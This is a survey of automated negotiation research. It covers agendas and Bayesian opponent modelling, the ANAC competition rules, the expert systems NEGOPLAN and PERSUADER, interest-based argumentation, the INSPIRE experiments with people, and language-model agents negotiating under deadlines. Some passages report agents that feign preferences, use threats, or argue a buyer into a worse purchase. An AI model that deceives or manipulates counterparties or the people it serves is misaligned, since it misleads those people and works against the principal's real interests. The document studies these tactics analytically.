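An agent can trade one issue against another only if both are negotiated at the same time. Fatima and colleagues compare bargaining over a complete package with settling issues one at a time, in an order called the agenda. Settling issues one at a time takes less computation, but it can miss the gains from such trades. If the firm and the printer agree first on the midpoint price of 80 and then on the midpoint delivery time of 6 weeks, each gets a utility of 0.5. Bargaining over both issues as a package, they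 could agree on a price of 70 and delivery in 8 weeks, which gives each a utility of 0.65.

The order in which issues are settled can matter too. Under the concession rule, an agent close to its deadline gives way on whatever issue is still open, so each side may want its most important issue settled early. Some systems fix the order beforehand. Fatima and colleagues let the agents choose the next issue as they bargain, but only from a list that someone else wrote.

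### Learning the counterparty's priorities

A trading agent does better if it can learn what the other side cares about. Jonker, Hindriks and colleagues (2012), in *Negotiating Agents*, describe how an agent can do this from the offers alone. A negotiation usually has only about 5 to 30 moves, and one offer reveals little, so the method needs strong assumptions. The agent assumes that the counterparty has an additive utility function, opens with its best outcome and then concedes roughly steadily. It holds several hypotheses about the counterparty's weights and scores, and after each offer it updates their probabilities by Bayes's rule:

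$$P(h \mid \text{offer}) \propto P(\text{offer} \mid h)\,P(h)$$

The agent estimates how likely an offer is under a hypothesis $h$ by predicting how much utility the counterparty should be asking for by now. If the offer's utility under $h$ is close to that prediction, $h$ becomes more probable.

Suppose the firm's agent thinks it equally likely that the printer's weights are 0.8 on price and 0.2 on time, or the reverse. The printer opens at 100 in 10 weeks, which is its best outcome under either set of weights, and then drops to 90 in 10 weeks. This lowers its utility to 0.8 if price matters more to it, but only to 0.95 if time does. The agent expects concessions of about 0.05, so the offer fits the hypothesis that time matters more. If the offer is four times as likely under that hypothesis as under the other, the agent raises the hypothesis's probability from 0.5 to 0.8. Equally strong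 new evidence would raise it to 0.94.

But an agent that expected concessions of 0.2 would draw the opposite conclusion from the same offer. Jonker and colleagues reduce this danger by assigning probabilities to a range of possible tactics, so the agent need not commit to one. In a simulated negotiation over a job, their learning agents reached a deal close to the efficient frontier, the set of Pareto-efficient agreements.

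They also propose a strategy that uses what the agent has learned. The agent first mirrors the counterparty's move, answering a concession with a similar concession and a selfish move with a selfish one. Then, among the contracts that would leave its own utility unchanged, it looks for the one that gives the counterparty the most. It gives this extra gain to the other side because, if two such agents each kept the gain, each would classify the other's move as selfish and reply in kind, and the talks could collapse.

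All the hypotheses concern issues already in the domain. The agent may become almost certain that the printer cares about time, but it cannot learn this way that the printer would give a discount for permission to use the job in its advertising, because no hypothesis includes a weight for advertising and Bayes's rule cannot add one.

### The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition

Since 2010, researchers have tested such methods against one another in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC). Its early editions used the Genius platform, and the 2026 leagues ran on NegMAS. In the main league, two agents take turns making offers on several issues, and each can accept, make a counter-offer or walk away.

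According to ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), the organisers give each agent its own utility function and reservation value, but not its opponent's. The first part of an agent's score is its advantage, which is its gain over its reservation value divided by the largest gain it could have made. With a reservation value of 0.4 and a best possible utility of 1, a deal worth 0.7 gives an advantage of 0.5.

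The 2026 edition added a point for deception, which the two agents split in proportion to how accurately each estimates the other's utility function. The organisers measure accuracy from 0 to 1 by comparing the estimated ranking of outcomes with the true one. If one agent's accuracy is 0.9 and its opponent's is 0.6, the first gets 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6 of the point and the second gets 0.4.

The rules use a story about two people dividing fruit to show why deception can be advantageous. Anna likes cherries best and bananas least, but leads Bart to believe that bananas are her favourite. She then "gives up" the bananas and takes the apples and cherries, and Bart thinks she has made a real concession. An agent that learns priorities from offers is vulnerable to the same trick, since it could make concessions in exchange for something the other side never wanted.

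Other recent changes have complicated the bargaining. The challenge described by ANAC (2025) was to make several deals with a sequence of opponents. In the Supply Chain Management League, which has run since 2019, an agent buys and sells for a simulated factory. According to ANAC's *Call for Submissions* for that league, the agent may hold several negotiations at once, and the value of one deal generally depends on the others.

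The Human-Agent Negotiation league, whose first full edition ended in August 2026, is the biggest change relevant to unlisted terms. Agents can send people written messages along with their offers, and people can reply in free text. ANAC's *Call for Submissions* describes a first round against language models that simulate people and a second round in which selected agents negotiate with real people. The organisers rank agents by the utility they achieve and also ask the human participants what they thought of the agents.

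Letting agents write free text does not let them make offers outside the listed issues. In ANAC's template for language-model entrants, each reply has one field for the message and another for the offer, which is a list of issue values. If a person bargaining over a laptop suggests adding a carrying case, and the case is not a listed issue, the agent can discuss it but cannot include it in the offer. ANAC also provides a prompt for telling an agent that its preferences have changed during the talks, and notes that this is rare. Even then, the agent receives the new preferences from the platform rather than working them out through the conversation.

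ANAC is therefore good evidence of how well agents bargain within an issue model. Because its rules give agents no chance to go beyond that model, it provides almost no evidence of whether they could. The human-agent league also requires all entrants that use a language model to use the same small language model, so its results would be weak evidence of what larger ones can do.

### What people still had to do in 2012

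Jonker and colleagues reviewed more than a decade of this work and concluded that agents could reach more efficient deals than people if the negotiation space was well understood. They cite experiments from 2005 that compared the two. The article also quotes the negotiation scholar Leigh Thompson, who wrote that fewer than 4 per cent of managers reached win-win outcomes when tested. Even when both sides wanted the same thing on an issue, people failed to notice half the time. A program that computes utilities can avoid much of this inefficiency.

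Jonker and colleagues thought that artificial intelligence could not easily acquire the common knowledge needed to understand the domain of a negotiation, or follow any conversation during it. People could find new relations between concepts, connect the subject of the talks to their own preferences, and read the other side's emotions. The article concludes that artificial intelligence could not handle negotiation alone and that people and agents should work as a team.

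Jonker and colleagues were building the Pocket Negotiator, a program meant to assist a human negotiator without replacing one. The prototype had one panel for the user's interests, one for preferences and one for possible offers. When users changed a preference, they immediately saw different offers and could reconsider. The researchers designed it this way because people facing a new decision often have no stable preferences and form them while answering questions.

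Experiments supported the claim that agents bargain well over known issues. The claim that they could not understand a domain was a judgement about the technology of the time. It was made years before language-model agents, which have general knowledge and can hold an open-ended conversation, so it doesn't establish what agents can do now. The observation about preferences still applies, because even a fluent agent has to help a buyer who has not decided how much faster delivery is worth.

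ANAC (2026) has also announced a team league for 2027, in which an agent and a person will negotiate together against a third party. The organisers will score the pair's joint result.

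## Systems built to change the issues or the preferences

An ANAC agent cannot add a carrying case to a laptop deal because the platform gives it no field for one. Researchers were building systems with more freedom in the 1980s, more than a decade before Faratin's group published its concession formula. Some could change the list of issues during a negotiation, and others could change how much the parties cared about an issue. These changes drew on sources such as a rule, a past contract, a stored list or the other side. The source helps show whether a system went beyond its issue model or only used more of it.

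### Rules that rewrite the problem

NEGOPLAN was an expert system shell, a program that reasons from rules its users write. Matwin, Szpakowicz and colleagues designed it for negotiations in which the issues, the relations between them and the parties' goals may all change (*Negoplan*, 1989). Gregory Kersten, one of its designers, later made the argument about compassion and context-dependent criteria.

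Kersten and Szpakowicz (1992) object in *Rules and Environments* that most decision models are closed, meaning they treat the decision maker, the surroundings and the problem as fixed. A manager with a closed model can work out how the market would react to a new project, but she is unlikely to consider how her firm would respond and how the market would react in turn, because the analysis grows too quickly.

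A NEGOPLAN user breaks a main goal down into smaller ones, ending with "facts" that can be checked directly. In a union's talks with management, the members' income is a goal, while overtime, paid holiday and the company's pension contribution are facts. Each fact is true if the union gets what it wants on that point, and the program looks for combinations of facts that achieve the main goal. If a large pay rise alone would be enough, the union can be flexible about the company's health-care contribution and use it as a bargaining chip.

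*A Negotiation-Based Model of Co-operative Decision-Making* (Szpakowicz, Koperczak and Kersten, 1992) describes two kinds of rule that apply when the other side responds. A response rule changes a party's position. For example, if management accepts a large pay rise and a small health-care contribution, the union gives way on pensions. A modification rule changes the goals by bringing in unused ones or removing ones in use. The program then looks for a new combination that achieves the revised goals.

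Suppose a user writes a modification rule for when management refuses any pay rise. The rule adds job security as a goal, with a two-year ban on redundancies as one of its facts. Job security plays no part in the talks until management refuses, when the program asks for the ban without anyone intervening. The issues under discussion have changed, but the user wrote the goal, the fact and the rule before the talks began.

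Kersten and Szpakowicz accept this limit. They assume that a program can build its representations from "a predefined, sufficiently rich set of elements". In their view, a decision can still be unique because familiar parts can form a unique combination. Szpakowicz and colleagues mention that a program could also learn new structures by being told about them, but they chose to combine known pieces.

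Kersten and three colleagues illustrated the approach with a hypothetical house purchase in *Restructurable Representations of Negotiation* (1991). A year later, Szpakowicz and colleagues ran six copies of NEGOPLAN as members of a Canadian government department. The deputy minister's program began with a one-line request to improve the department's telephone enquiry service, and the exchanges between the programs added a voice-recognition system, a budget and a timetable. But the idea of voice recognition came from a real project the researchers had studied, and an operator led the programs through every step by hand. In earlier work, two linked copies had settled a dispute between a union and management without an operator.

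### Clauses from past disputes

Katia Sycara's program PERSUADER mediated between a union and a company. It used case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and adapting its solution.

In *Patching up Old Plans*, Sycara (1988) follows the program through a dispute at Thompson Inc., a maker of aeroplane frames. The union wants a 15 per cent wage increase, a 7 per cent pension increase, no subcontracting, and strict seniority, which would make the longest-serving workers the first to be promoted and the last to lose their jobs. The company offers no increases and wants unlimited subcontracting and no seniority rule.

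PERSUADER finds no contract from a direct competitor, so it starts from one at Baker Inc., which makes car chassis. That contract raised wages by 10 per cent and pensions by 4 per cent, and allowed subcontracting for limited periods. It had no clause on promotions and layoffs, so the program takes one based on both seniority and ability from another company's contract. Adjusting for industry and region brings the increases to 12 and 5 per cent. Thompson has recently made losses of 3 per cent, and a stored rule subtracts half of that from each increase, leaving 10.5 and 3.5 per cent.

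So far PERSUADER has only set values for issues that the parties raised. Before proposing the deal, however, it searches its records for similar terms that caused trouble. It finds a case where a company used subcontractors instead of recalling laid-off workers, and it adds a condition that union members must not lose work. The company then objects to the seniority clause because many of its key employees are junior and would be laid off first. PERSUADER finds an old dispute with the same objection and copies the solution, which lets the company name key employees who are exempt from the seniority rule in layoffs.

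Neither side's opening demands included this exemption, but PERSUADER already had the clause in its memory. *Persuasive Argumentation in Resolution of Collective Bargaining Impasses* (Sycara-Cyranski, 1985), an earlier paper by the same researcher, describes a similar dispute at a textile company. In that example, the remembered case also supplied a trade. The union had accepted an exemption for key employees in return for "superseniority" for its officers and stewards, which protects them from layoffs even if they have not worked there long.

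*Finding Creative Solutions in Adversarial Impasses* also describes more general strategies that PERSUADER stores for satisfying conflicting goals fully or in part. The program checks these strategies against the goals of the parties in a dispute. Its solutions are creative in the sense that it applies a known strategy to a new dispute. PERSUADER also saves its own successes and failures, along with the reason for each failure where it can find one, so its stock of solutions can grow after the designer has finished. However, it builds much of each new contract from older ones.

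When a party rejects a proposal, PERSUADER tries to change the party's mind before changing the proposal. Sycara explains that rewriting a clause to satisfy one side may make the other side withdraw its agreement.

The program can use arguments to try to change how important an issue seems to a party. If a union refuses a wage offer, the program can argue that higher wages would make the company uncompetitive and lead to layoffs, which should work if the union cares more about jobs than pay. The program can also try to change what the party thinks an offer is worth. If a union considers an extra 10 cents an hour for health benefits too low, the program can cite similar unions that settled for that or less. Sycara-Cyranski ranks six types of argument by their usual strength, from appeals to moral principle (the weakest) to threats (the strongest).

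The program chooses an argument using a tree of the party's goals. A company's tree has profit at the top, with lower production costs and higher sales beneath it. If the company rejects seniority, the program can argue that seniority improves morale, which makes the plant more efficient and reduces costs. If the company accepts this argument, it still pursues profit but now values seniority more as a means to it.

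Sycara-Cyranski also gives union and company negotiators personal career goals alongside the goals of the organisation they represent. This is realistic, but an argument could then persuade a negotiator without benefiting the workers or the company. A principal whose agent is persuaded during a negotiation has the same reason to worry.

### Adding an issue from a stored list

The 1999 design by Faratin and colleagues, in which agents add optional issues from a catalogue, was meant for telecommunications. When a person wants to hold a video meeting, their agent negotiates the time and cost with the other participants' agents. It also buys the service from a service provider's agent, which buys capacity from network providers.

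Connection quality can be divided into several issues, including bandwidth, delay and packet loss (the share of data that never arrives). A service provider may begin by negotiating only bandwidth. If it demands a lot of bandwidth, the network provider may add packet loss to the negotiation. If the customer later settles for an audio call, the service provider may remove bandwidth.

The agent chooses which issue to add by this rule:

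$$\text{add}(J^t) = \arg\max_{j \in J - J^t} \; \max_{x[j] \in D_j} V^a(x^t . x[j])$$

Here $J$ is the full catalogue of issues, $J^t$ is the set under negotiation at time $t$, and $D_j$ contains the permitted values of issue $j$. The agent tries adding each unused issue to its current offer $x^t$ at each permitted value, and picks the addition that scores highest under its own scoring function $V^a$. The counterparty can accept the new list, propose a different one or carry on with the old one.

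A similar rule removes the optional issue whose absence leaves the agent with the highest score. A more cooperative version removes the issue whose absence makes the two sides' latest offers most alike. Faratin and colleagues could not design an equivalent rule for adding issues, because the counterparty has not yet made an offer on a new issue.

The weights must add up to 1, so they have to change whenever the list of issues does. Faratin's group notes this but gives no formula for the new weights, which affect how an agent scores an offer. For example, a service provider's agent might give price a weight of 0.5, bandwidth 0.3 and packet loss 0.2. An offer that scores 0.6 on price, 0.7 on bandwidth and 0.1 on packet loss would then score 0.53 overall. If the agent drops packet loss and scales up the other two weights in proportion, the same offer scores 0.64, even though the connection would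 lose just as much data. The group had not yet tested the design when they published it.

Lopes, Novais and Coelho, in *The Evolution of Negotiation and Impasse in Two-Party Multi-issue Bargaining*, give an agent a more definite reason to add an issue. Each agent sorts its issues into major ones, which go on the agenda, and minor ones, which it keeps back. If the counterparty keeps refusing reasonable offers, the agent looks for a minor issue where it estimates it would lose less by conceding than the other side would gain, and adds that issue to the agenda.

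Their example is another version of the dispute between a sales director and a logistics director over two orders of suits. Logistics insists that the work will take four months, but the customer wants it in two. With only quantities and dates on the agenda, the best deal is worth 0.65 to each director on a scale from 0 to 1, but Logistics holds out for more. Sales then offers Logistics the right to attend some of its meetings. This raises the deal's value to 0.725 for Logistics and lowers it to 0.55 for Sales, because Sales concedes the new issue entirely. Sales is still better off than with no deal, which is worth 0.

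The mathematics supports this procedure less than it seems to. It assumes two rational players who know each other's preferences, and it predicts that they will agree at once, both before and after the meetings are raised. Logistics has already refused the first deal, contrary to that prediction. The calculation shows that the new offer is better for Logistics, which may help, but not that Logistics will accept it. Lopes, Novais and Coelho had planned but not yet run an experiment on how often adding issues prevents an impasse.

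### Asking what a demand is for

In argumentation-based negotiation, agents give reasons as well as offers. Jennings and colleagues explain that an agent limited to offers cannot tell the other side that the law forbids a sale, or that an item will be out of stock until next month. The other side may then waste time raising its offer for something it cannot have. Arguments can also be threats, promises of a reward, or appeals to prefer one option over another.

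Interest-based negotiation uses such exchanges to look for another way to meet a party's underlying goal. Rahwan and colleagues give the example of two children fighting over a banana. One wants to eat it, and the other wants the peel to make the teacher slip. Once they exchange reasons, both can have what they want. An issue model that listed the banana as a single item could not express this deal, which requires the fruit and the peel to be separate issues.

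Their design stores the links between an agent's goals, the steps that would achieve them and the beliefs that justify them. They argue that disputes about goals need different moves from disputes about facts. For example, a seller can correct a buyer who thinks a red car is green. A buyer who wants a green car has made no such mistake, but the seller can still show that a green car would not serve the buyer's purpose, or that something else would serve it too.

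Their main example begins with a buyer's agent asking for a station wagon and a seller's agent agreeing to sell one. The buyer offers $10,000, the seller refuses, and the buyer has nothing further to offer. An agent that could only make offers would now have to raise its price or leave.

The seller asks what the wagon is for, and the buyer replies that it is a means to having a big car. The seller answers that a modern sedan would also meet that goal. The buyer adds this new link to its knowledge base and compares the two ways to reach its goal. It then asks for a sedan, again proposing $10,000, and the seller accepts.

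The buyer kept the same goal and price, and changed only its belief about how to reach the goal. The seller learned the goal by asking, and told the buyer about the substitute. In the banana case, both sides have to reveal a goal before they can find the agreement.

Rahwan and colleagues also show a less helpful use of the same moves. The seller can ask why the buyer wants a big car, and the buyer says he has a big family. The seller then argues that the buyer is young and that young people should not drive big cars. If the buyer accepts this, he may end up with a sedan that suits his family badly. Revealing a goal can help the other side meet it or talk the buyer out of it. The researchers recognise that agents may prefer to hide their reasons, and they recommend sharing them mainly where both sides know too little to find a good deal alone.

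### Flexible early systems and fixed later ones

Some old expert systems were more flexible than many newer agents, though people sometimes say the reverse. By 1989 NEGOPLAN's designers were working on negotiations in which the issues and goals could change, and PERSUADER could propose clauses that neither party had asked for. Many later utility-based agents, including those in ANAC's 2026 leagues, could only choose among contracts in a fixed domain. The print-buying program with four rules was rigid, however, and rejected a better deal than the one it was demanding.

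The field also did not move steadily from one approach to the other. Faratin's group published its concession formula for a fixed set of issues in 1998 and its rules for adding and removing issues in 1999. Both were for utility-based agents, so the researchers could use a utility function without keeping the issues fixed.

A fixed domain has practical advantages. An agent can use the same concession rule to bargain over print runs, jobs or laptops once someone has supplied the numbers, and organisers can compare hundreds of agents on the same problem. The flexibility of the early programs depended on a great deal of work by people who knew the subject. NEGOPLAN needed a new set of goals and rules for each kind of dispute, and PERSUADER needed a library of labour contracts.

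The early systems also differed in how much they did without human help. Sycara (1990), in *Persuasive Argumentation in Negotiation*, contrasts PERSUADER with decision-support programs, which leave the decisions to human negotiators. NEGOPLAN began as a decision-support program. Its user supplied the structure of the problem and chose among the alternatives, so some of its flexibility came from the user.

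### Who supplied the value of a new term

None of these publications demonstrates a system that determined an issue's value when neither its designer nor its user had stored any information about it. PERSUADER and the interest-based design come closest, in different ways.

NEGOPLAN mostly represents negotiations through goals that a party either achieves or fails to achieve. A ban on redundancies is relevant in the union's program because someone judged that it bears on job security and wrote a rule connecting the two. The agents designed by Faratin and colleagues need a stored scoring function for every issue in the catalogue. Lopes and colleagues go further and assume that each side knows how the other values the issues, including the one that the agent has held back.

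PERSUADER could add a missing concern to its model of a party. When Thompson Inc. rejected the seniority clause during the talks, the company gave its reason and said how important it was, much as a principal might answer an agent's question. The program then judged possible changes by whether they would raise the objector's satisfaction by more than they might lower the other side's. Sycara does not show this calculation for the key-employee exemption. The program still had to estimate how satisfied the union would be with the exemption, which the union had not yet seen.

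PERSUADER could tolerate errors in such estimates because it was a mediator. If it overestimated the value of the exemption, the union could refuse, and the program would try something else. But if a buyer's agent with authority to sign makes a similar mistake, the buyer is bound by the resulting contract.

In the interest-based design, an agent can get a new option from its counterparty. The buyer's agent, for example, started without the information that a sedan could serve as a big car. Rahwan and colleagues assume that the agent then compares the cost of each plan with the worth of the goals it achieves, but they do not specify the details and report no working program. The design still suggests that an agent might value an unlisted term by deriving its worth from a listed goal.

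In the machine sale, suppose the buyer has told its agent how much avoiding a major fault is worth, but has never mentioned service contracts. If the seller offers one and says that its technicians will prevent every major fault, the agent can value the contract using the goal it already has.

But the agent has only the seller's claim about how well the contract serves that goal, so it will overvalue the contract if the technicians would miss some faults. The buyer may also dislike having outside technicians in its factory because they could see a confidential product. If nobody has given the agent a goal about confidentiality, it will ignore this risk when valuing the contract.

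## Experiments with people: settling for less than the model's best

People sometimes refuse a deal that their own stated preferences rate as better. They may have noticed something the issue model leaves out, like the buyer who doesn't want outside technicians to see a confidential product. Or they may be tired, suspicious of the computer or mistaken. Many users of INSPIRE, the web system that Kersten and Mallory discussed, refused such deals.

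### How INSPIRE scored a deal

Kersten and Noronha (1997), in *Negotiation Via the World Wide Web*, describe the case that every user negotiated. One user represented Cypress Cycles, a bicycle maker, and the other represented Itex Manufacturing, which wanted to sell it parts. They had to settle the price, the delivery time, the payment terms and the returns policy for defective parts. Each issue had a short list of options, which gave 180 possible contracts. Users learned from the instructions which options were better for their company, but decided for themselves how much each issue mattered.

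INSPIRE built a utility function for each user in three steps, which took about 15 minutes according to *Negotiation and the Web* (Kersten and Noronha, 1998). The user divided 100 points among the four issues, rated the options within each issue, and then rated several complete contracts. The system used linear regression to find the option scores that best fitted the ratings of complete contracts. The utility function was additive, so the score of any other contract was the sum of its four option scores.

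The two sides then exchanged offers and written messages anonymously. If they reached an agreement, INSPIRE used both utility functions to check whether it was Pareto-efficient. Suppose a more generous returns policy would raise Cypress's score by 15 and lower Itex's by 8, while earlier payment would lower Cypress's by 6 and raise Itex's by 14. Making both changes would leave Cypress 9 points better off and Itex 6 points better off, so the original agreement would not be efficient.

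The system selected up to five such improvements. Some gave the whole gain to one side, and others split it between the two. The pair could adopt one of them, make new offers or keep their agreement. Continuing to negotiate carried no risk, because the original agreement stood unless both sides agreed to replace it.

### How many people declined

Kersten and Mallory report that over 1,000 people negotiated through INSPIRE between December 1996 and March 1998. About 59 per cent reached a compromise, and 46 per cent of those compromises were efficient. Of the people who reached an inefficient compromise, 82 per cent did not want to continue negotiating.

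Kersten and Noronha published the same three percentages in 1997 for only 390 negotiators, so the 1998 figures may describe this smaller group. The 1997 counts also contain an error, because they show 228 people reaching an agreement but the efficient and inefficient cases add up to 238.

The figures in *Negotiating Inefficient Compromises* (Cray and Kersten, 1999) are more reliable. Of the 528 people who reached an agreement, 318 (60.2 per cent) had an inefficient one. Only 66 of those 318 continued after agreeing, and 40 of them moved to an efficient agreement, about one in eight of the people who could have improved their deal.

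It is not entirely clear what the others turned down. Kersten and Noronha (1997), in *Supporting International Negotiation with a WWW-Based System*, write at one point that INSPIRE showed the better contracts only after both users had agreed to a search. In the 1998 and 1999 reports, the system displays these contracts along with the invitation to continue. If some of those who declined had to answer before seeing the contracts, they refused a search rather than a particular better deal.

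An inefficient agreement can also come from a misunderstanding. In one negotiation, a user called "ldias" made a fourth offer that was worse for both sides than his third. He thought he was conceding, but his counterpart, "misty", thought he was hardening his position and quickly accepted. INSPIRE suggested better contracts, and the two kept negotiating until they reached an efficient one.

### Why they may have declined

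The refusals are consistent with Kersten and Mallory's idea of context-dependent criteria, such as fairness or empathy, but they do not show which criteria the users had in mind. Cray and Kersten found that users who stopped and users who went on did not differ in how friendly they thought their counterpart had been. This is weak evidence against empathy as the main reason, and weaker evidence against fairness, since a user can want a fair deal with an unfriendly counterpart.

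Some users may have distrusted the computer. Kersten and Mallory suggest that distrust might return when the system proposes another solution after a difficult negotiation. But Kersten and Noronha report that users gave the utility scores an average rating of 2.4 on a scale from 1 (extremely helpful) to 7, and that 61 per cent said they would use INSPIRE or something like it in real negotiations. People who declined to continue valued the scores about as highly as people who went on, so general distrust of the scores doesn't explain the refusals well. A user might still trust her own scores but doubt a suggestion that also depended on her counterpart's scores, which she could not see.

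People may also have stopped because they were tired of bargaining. INSPIRE did not pay its users, and students who used it in a course received no marks for their deals, so they had little to gain from a few extra points. If fatigue made people stop, those who had made the most offers should have been the least willing to continue. Cray and Kersten found the opposite, and the time left before the deadline made no difference. But people who made many offers may have been keener from the start, so this does not rule out fatigue among the rest.

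Users may also have felt that the matter was closed once they had agreed. Gimpel adds in *Endogenous Preferences in Multi-Issue Bargaining* that they may not have wanted to admit they could have done better. INSPIRE's results cannot show whether either explanation is right, because the system made these suggestions only after an agreement. No comparison group saw the same contracts during the bargaining.

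Gimpel's own explanation is that the bargaining changed people's preferences. People tend to value something more once they own it, and he thinks they also become attached to terms that the other side has merely offered. In April 2005 he tested this by having students negotiate a flat rental with a software landlord. They bargained over the monthly rent and whether the flat would have a lift and a balcony. The landlord included a lift in every offer to one group and in no offer to another.

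A second landlord then offered everyone the same final contract, and Gimpel measured how much the rent would have to change to make up for losing the lift. Students who had seen a lift in every offer wanted an average of 12.9 a month, while those who had never seen one wanted 4.9. Two other groups showed a similar difference for the balcony, 31.3 against 3.9. Neither pair of groups differed significantly on the feature Gimpel had not manipulated. The experiment was small, with 42 usable participants, and the only reward was a lottery prize that did not depend on their choices.

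The same effect could have occurred in INSPIRE. A Cypress user who had seen a generous returns policy in several offers might refuse to give it up, even for a large price cut that was worth more under her original scores. INSPIRE let users revise their scores during the talks but not after an agreement, because later changes could have altered which contracts were efficient. It may therefore have evaluated some agreements using preferences that users no longer held. This explanation differs from Kersten and Mallory's because all the relevant issues were already in the model and only their weights had changed.

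The scores might also have been wrong from the beginning. Vetschera (2006), in *The Impact of Preference Structures in Multi-Issue Negotiations*, found that INSPIRE users who gave an issue more weight bargained harder over it and did better on it, so the scores measured something real. But Gimpel cites Vetschera as finding that about a quarter of negotiators acted inconsistently with their scores. Changes in preferences or errors in measuring them could explain this.

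A better experiment could separate several of these explanations. Researchers could ask users to rate the contracts again after agreeing. If the suggested contract no longer scored higher, the users' preferences had changed or the first ratings had been wrong. If it still scored higher and users still refused it, they might have had a reason outside the four issues, distrusted the computer, or wanted to finish. Presenting the same suggestion as a human mediator's idea would test for distrust. Paying users according to their final score would test whether they had lacked a reason to continue.

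The explanation matters for anyone who lets an agent negotiate, because an agent that followed its user's original scores would have accepted every one of these improvements. That would have helped a user who was too tired to continue, but it would have gone against the wishes of a user who thought the new contract unfair.

### How well people do on listed issues

INSPIRE also gives some idea of how well people bargain over a fixed list. In Cray and Kersten's data, about 40 per cent of the people who reached an agreement reached an efficient one. This is much higher than Leigh Thompson's figure for managers who reached win-win outcomes, but the two are not directly comparable, because the share of efficient agreements depends partly on how many of the possible contracts are efficient, and because INSPIRE showed users the score of every offer. Kersten and Noronha did not run the same case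 without computer support, so they could not measure how much the scores helped.

Gimpel lists several biases that researchers have used to explain missed gains. Many negotiators assume they are dividing a fixed amount, so they don't look for trades that would help both sides. Some think that whatever is good for the other side must be bad for them, or value a proposal less because the other side made it. A utility-based agent doesn't have to share these biases.

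INSPIRE could not measure people's ability to add issues, which is more relevant to unlisted terms. Users could mention anything in a message, but a formal offer had to consist of one option for each of the same four issues. The researchers planned a successor, INSS, that would let users add or remove issues and options during the talks. When someone added an option, such as a new returns policy, both users would have to tell the software how much they valued it.

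How badly an agent that never adds an issue compares with people depends on how often people add issues without prompting. Neither INSPIRE nor Gimpel's experiment shows this, so they give no human baseline for this ability.

### Agents against people

In *Automated Negotiations*, Lin and Kraus reviewed agents tested against human negotiators. They counted an agent as proficient if it could get the best possible agreement for itself. They concluded that such agents could be built, though the individual results were more mixed.

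QOAgent negotiated over several issues under a deadline without knowing the other side's preferences, which it estimated by Bayesian updating over a fixed set of possible opponents. It reached more agreements than its human counterparts and scored higher. The two sides' combined score was also higher when QOAgent took part than when two people negotiated.

Another successful agent played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can only accept or refuse. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. The agent played a new person each time, raising its offer after a refusal and lowering it after an acceptance, and earned more than people did on average.

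Other agents only matched people. AutONA, which bargained over price and quantity, at first did worse than people and left many negotiations unfinished because it was not aggressive enough. After its designers adjusted it, it performed about as well as people.

The performance of an agent designed by Jonker and colleagues depended on its opponent. Agent buyers facing agent sellers usually did better than human buyers facing human sellers. But human buyers facing agent sellers did somewhat better than the agent buyers had. The researchers thought this was because the people forced the agents to concede more than the people did. An agent can therefore be good at finding efficient deals and still concede too much to a stubborn person.

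People may also apply different standards to a machine. Lin and Kraus cite an ultimatum-game experiment in which people rejected unfair offers from other people significantly more often than unfair offers from a computer. This supports Kersten and Mallory's view that fairness depends on the encounter as well as the terms. An agent that learned from negotiations between people might therefore misjudge which offers people will accept from it.

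Only one system in the review could process natural language. In it, trainees had to persuade a virtual doctor to move a clinic out of a war zone. The program reasoned about what the trainee wanted and how much to trust them, but it could not consider arbitrary offers from a person. The other agents used structured or partly structured language, and Lin and Kraus named a richer negotiating language as a challenge for future work.

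Jacob Crandall, Michael Goodrich and colleagues (2018) studied compromise in repeated games, where the same two players face the same choices many times. GovCIO Media's *No Lie* reports that they tested pairs of people, pairs of machines and mixed pairs in three games. Machines using their algorithm, S#, usually did better than people at finding compromises that benefited both players.

S# could also send short messages, for example to accept a proposal or threaten a player who had broken a deal. These messages doubled cooperation. About half of the people lied at some point, but S#'s designers had programmed it not to. Crandall said that two people who were honest and loyal to each other would have done as well as two machines. The machines' advantage therefore seems to have come mainly from keeping agreements, not from finding solutions that people could not see.

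Taking turns is a simple example of compromise in a repeated game. Two drivers who meet every morning at a one-lane bridge can agree to take turns waiting, and a program could learn to do the same. But if the only permitted moves are "go" and "wait", neither driver can offer to leave home ten minutes earlier. Crandall's players were similarly restricted, because they could find a better pattern of moves but could only use the moves the researchers had chosen.

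## Experiments with language-model agents

A language-model agent can propose anything it can put into words, so it could offer to leave home ten minutes earlier. Its principal can also state aims in words. For example, a firm might write, "Buy the machine for at most 100. Every breakdown costs us a week of production." The agent then has a good reason to ask about service, even though nobody has listed it as an issue.

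The value a language-model agent will assign to service is harder to predict. A utility-based agent always assigns the same value to the same offer, but a language-model agent has no utility function unless someone supplies one, so it generates an estimate when it needs to value a service contract. That estimate may differ the next time, may not be higher for two years of service than for one, and may not be close to what the firm would pay.

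Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, similarly contrast language models with older knowledge-based programs. Developers could read the facts and rules in those programs and trace each conclusion, but the programs failed on questions outside their rules. A language model can respond to almost any question, but its knowledge is spread through the weights of a neural network and is hard to inspect. A principal also cannot permanently correct the model by telling it a fact, because a fact in the instructions affects only that session.

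Bădică and colleagues point out that natural language is also ambiguous. Two agents might both accept "full service" when one means a yearly inspection and the other means repairs within a day. So an agent that can write down a new term may still misjudge its value or meaning, and may lack the authority to accept it.

### Good offers that nobody accepted

In several recent experiments, language-model agents received a fixed list of issues and a private table of points. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of agents negotiated a job offer as hiring manager and candidate. They had to settle seven issues: salary, start date, location, holiday, training budget, first salary review and the start of insurance cover. Each agent could walk away and take an alternative worth 4,500 points.

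The tables rewarded trade-offs across issues. The manager got 4,000 points for a start on 1 August and none for 1 October, while the candidate got 1,200 for the October date and none for August. The candidate got 4,000 points for ten days' holiday, and the manager got 1,200 for no holiday. If they chose the midpoint on both issues, a start on 1 September and five days' holiday, each got 2,600. If the candidate accepted the August start and the manager accepted ten days' holiday, each got 4,000.

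The agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to agree, and the simulation deducted time for each message as if it were spoken at 150 words a minute. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each time limit under each condition. Agents based on GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations when they were told only the total time at the start. They reached a deal in 97 of 300 when each incoming message also showed the seconds remaining.

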